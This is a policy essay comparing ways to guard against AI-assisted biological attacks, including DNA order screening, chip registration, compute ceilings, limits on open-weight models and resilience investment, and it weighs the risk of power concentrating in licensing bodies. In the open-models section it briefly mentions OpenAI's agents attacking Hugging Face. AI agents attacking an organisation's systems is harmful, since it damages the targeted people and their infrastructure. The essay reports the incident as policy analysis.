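Vaccines take longer to develop than most software fixes. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast, but a buffer of four to seven months would have ended well before December, and most people then waited months for a dose.

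Vaccine developers may not be able to use the buffer at all, because even if they know that novices will soon be able to make dangerous pathogens, they won't know which one an attacker will choose. Toner therefore favours measures that work against many diseases, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine and factories that can quickly switch to a new product. These could take years. Governments can buy protective equipment and expand outbreak monitoring much sooner, so those are more realistic uses of a short buffer.

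Defences also take longer to distribute in biology than in software. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day and withdraw it if it causes problems. A vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and transport, and people have to agree to take it, while the disease continues to spread. AI might greatly shorten the design stage but do little to speed up the rest.

However, an attacker faces physical delays too. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that an attacker must obtain materials, use specialised equipment and apply practical skill. Each step gives society a chance to intervene, whether or not the attacker used AI.

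#### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Orders for synthetic DNA are one such opportunity. Many laboratories send a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and checks that anyone ordering a worrying sequence has a legitimate reason.

Synthetic DNA has some of the features that make chips easy to control. It is a physical product, and the supplier knows who ordered it and can refuse to sell. Unlike a compute threshold, screening orders doesn't become less effective when someone finds a more efficient way to train a model. It also affects only people who order DNA, who are far fewer than the people who use AI.

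An attacker can get around DNA screening by looking for a supplier that doesn't screen, just as one can look for a hosted model with weak safeguards. Voluntary screening is therefore much less useful than a rule that covers every supplier. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included screening rules, but it is no longer in force. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, accepts that securing all of these would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

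### Power in the hands of a few

Howard, an AI researcher and a founder of the group fast.ai, wrote his essay in reply to Anderljung and colleagues' case for regulating frontier developers. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help with harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. If the law demands such a guarantee, a company can only keep the model to itself and sell a restricted service. The people inside the company with access to the full model would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate them.

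He expects others to respond by stealing the weights, training their own models or seeking jobs with access. A board that issued licences would be especially attractive to them, and to companies that wanted to keep out competitors. He thinks the board could become the most powerful group in the world.

Thresholds exempt almost everyone who builds models, which is the usual reply to Howard. That reply is inadequate, because permission to train a small model doesn't give anyone access to the largest ones. A better reply is that power would concentrate even without regulation, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Howard himself expects those with the best models to use them to build better ones.

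His objection also applies more to some policies than to others. Licences and bans on publishing weights can widen the gap between the leading companies and everyone else, because the leaders may continue to advance. A ceiling on training narrows the gap by holding the leaders back, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever enforces it.

Leicht's main concern in *Locked Down* is that power. He describes how the US government stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos Preview and asked OpenAI to delay a release, though no law clearly governed such decisions. Companies comply because they fear something worse. He expects officials to add controls after each scare, and intelligence agencies to classify the information that outsiders would need to challenge those controls.

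Leicht doesn't think anyone can entirely prevent power from becoming concentrated, since the dangers of AI are real and governments will respond to them. He wants to divide that power by involving civilian agencies, protecting whistleblowers and giving independent evaluators a formal role, so he supports passing a law such as the FRONTIER Act soon. His proposals reduce the danger of concentration more convincingly than exemptions for small builders do.

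### Surveillance of computers

Howard also argues that a compute limit would require surveillance of personal computers, because people could train a large model together over the internet. In 2023 he wrote that more of the world's computing capacity was used for games than for AI.

Rahman's later cost estimates make this look unlikely for the largest models, especially since volunteers' gaming computers would have much less memory than the sites he considered. Howard's objection is stronger against the much lower limit in the draft treaty.

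Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends rules that apply only to specialised AI chips, which a government can register without inspecting anybody's laptop. The post is about "Plan A", a proposed agreement in which the United States and China would each know where all the chips are, so neither would have to trust the other.

Not all readers of the blog were persuaded. Some buy old server hardware for home use, and today's data-centre chips may later be cheap second-hand. Others doubted that the law could keep separating AI chips from graphics chips, which do similar mathematics, once manufacturers had a reason to design products that fell just outside the definition. One reply was that regulators routinely draw arbitrary lines, and that a line with a generous margin would not affect consumer products.

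According to a passage from the plan quoted in the Astral Codex Ten comments, governments might also need to cap ordinary consumer chips, or redesign them so that they can't train AI, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

Chip rules therefore need not affect ordinary computers today, but their supporters can't promise that this will last if the limit has to keep falling for decades. Rules meant only to cause a short delay can avoid the problem altogether.

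### Lost research and competition

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued in November 2026 that restrictions on open models are more dangerous than the models themselves. Open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt, and they give customers an alternative to a few large companies. Cato expects that government restrictions on American open models would make the country's AI industry less competitive abroad.

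Cato cites a study which found that open models achieve more than 90% of closed models' performance. Restricting them would therefore sacrifice more, but a model nearly as capable as a closed one may also be nearly as dangerous, with fewer safeguards.

Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, while defending itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. (Cato also cites the attack but wrongly attributes it to Claude.) An organisation under attack may have to give a model malicious code, which a hosted model might refuse to analyse, or private data it doesn't want to send to another company.

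Gomes is more concerned about countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those have GPUs available. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China about 15%. Governments and companies elsewhere can download an open model and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Without open models, they depend on a foreign company that can raise its prices or cut them off.

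Gomes also argues that restrictions can displace risk instead of reducing it, because people who lose access turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or private copies that nobody monitors. As evidence of demand for banned tools, he cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using banned chatbots. However, employees using chatbots to save time are weak evidence of what terrorists would do. Displacement helps an attacker only if an equally capable model exists elsewhere, which is likely if the United States acts alone but less so if China joins it.

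Exemptions address worries about research better than worries about power. Most current laws would not affect a university that trains a modest model or adapts an existing one. But researchers who depend on leading open models would lose future versions if a law banned their publication, even if it placed no direct limits on universities. A ceiling on training would deprive everyone of better models, including doctors who only use hosted ones.

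### A test for extraordinary measures

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a way to judge when a restriction needs an unusually strong justification. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic processes. The table applies their test to four measures.

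| Measure | Acts before anyone demonstrates harm | Burdens people who aren't responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | Slightly | No, if a legislature requires it |
| California's SB 53 | Partly | Slightly | No |
| US demand to withhold Claude Fable 5 from foreigners | Largely | Yes, the company and its users | Largely |
| Draft treaty with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Yes | Heavily | No, if legislatures approve it |

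Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders, yet screening is precautionary and mostly inconveniences innocent scientists. The test therefore shows how much evidence a measure's supporters should have to provide, but it can't show that the measure is wrong. The size of the burden a measure imposes matters as much as the number of columns with a "yes". SB 53 needs little evidence because its burden is small. A treaty that stopped frontier training for decades would need a great deal. The uplift studies don't provide it, although concern about losing control of AI might justify such a treaty.

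The essay also asks whether a less restrictive alternative exists, and it favours *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. It points to computer security, where worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies improved their software, paid people to report weaknesses and sent out fixes more quickly, and governments did not respond by restricting access to the internet. Automated tools that found flaws faster than any person could were free to download, and they became standard for defenders, who had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

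This is good evidence that society can absorb dangerous software tools, but weaker evidence about biology, where one failure might kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the transition was painful, and that teenagers brought down major websites during it.

Supporters of early regulation reply that it can also protect liberty, because a successful attack could lead to much harsher measures than anyone is proposing now. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed hurriedly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which expanded executive power. Kapoor and Narayanan share this fear but conclude that governments should invest in resilience before a crisis forces them into more onerous controls.

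The prospect of a backlash after an attack is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't favour restriction over defence, because either could prevent the attack. There is also a limit to how severe a restriction it can justify, since a government that imposed harsh restrictions to avoid harsher ones later might already have given up the liberty it meant to protect.

### What the two camps agree and disagree about

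Sastry and colleagues, who support restriction, also want defences, and critics of restriction often accept some delay. Toner does, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Even Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, thought a two-week delay was worthwhile. Premise 6's claim about cost is convincing for delays of this kind, which sacrifice little and make defence more effective, but nobody has shown that it holds for a long ban on training.

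Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If a new threat appears every few years, a delay of several months and steady investment may be enough. If threats arrive every few months, defenders will still be dealing with one when the next appears, and only a limit on the models would give them time to catch up.

People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Those who think mostly about software can point to decades in which defenders adapted, while those who think mostly about epidemics have more reason to want restrictions, though not necessarily a ceiling on all frontier training. Filtering biological training data, screening DNA orders and withholding the few models that cross a biological threshold would target that danger with much less disruption.

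Even if everyone agrees on a restriction's downsides, whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a restriction halves the chance of an attack that would kill a million people. If the chance without the restriction is 1% a year, the restriction prevents an average of 5,000 deaths a year. If it is 1 in 100,000, the restriction prevents an average of five, and delaying a single useful drug could easily do more harm.

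Finally, the camps differ in whom they trust. Howard distrusts both the leading companies and the officials who would license them. Leicht would rather rely on independent evaluators than on intelligence agencies. Adaptation also needs a competent government to fund hospital security, coordinate agencies and maintain stockpiles for years. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the US government has been bad at this kind of work, and that restrictions are tempting partly because the president can impose them without much help.
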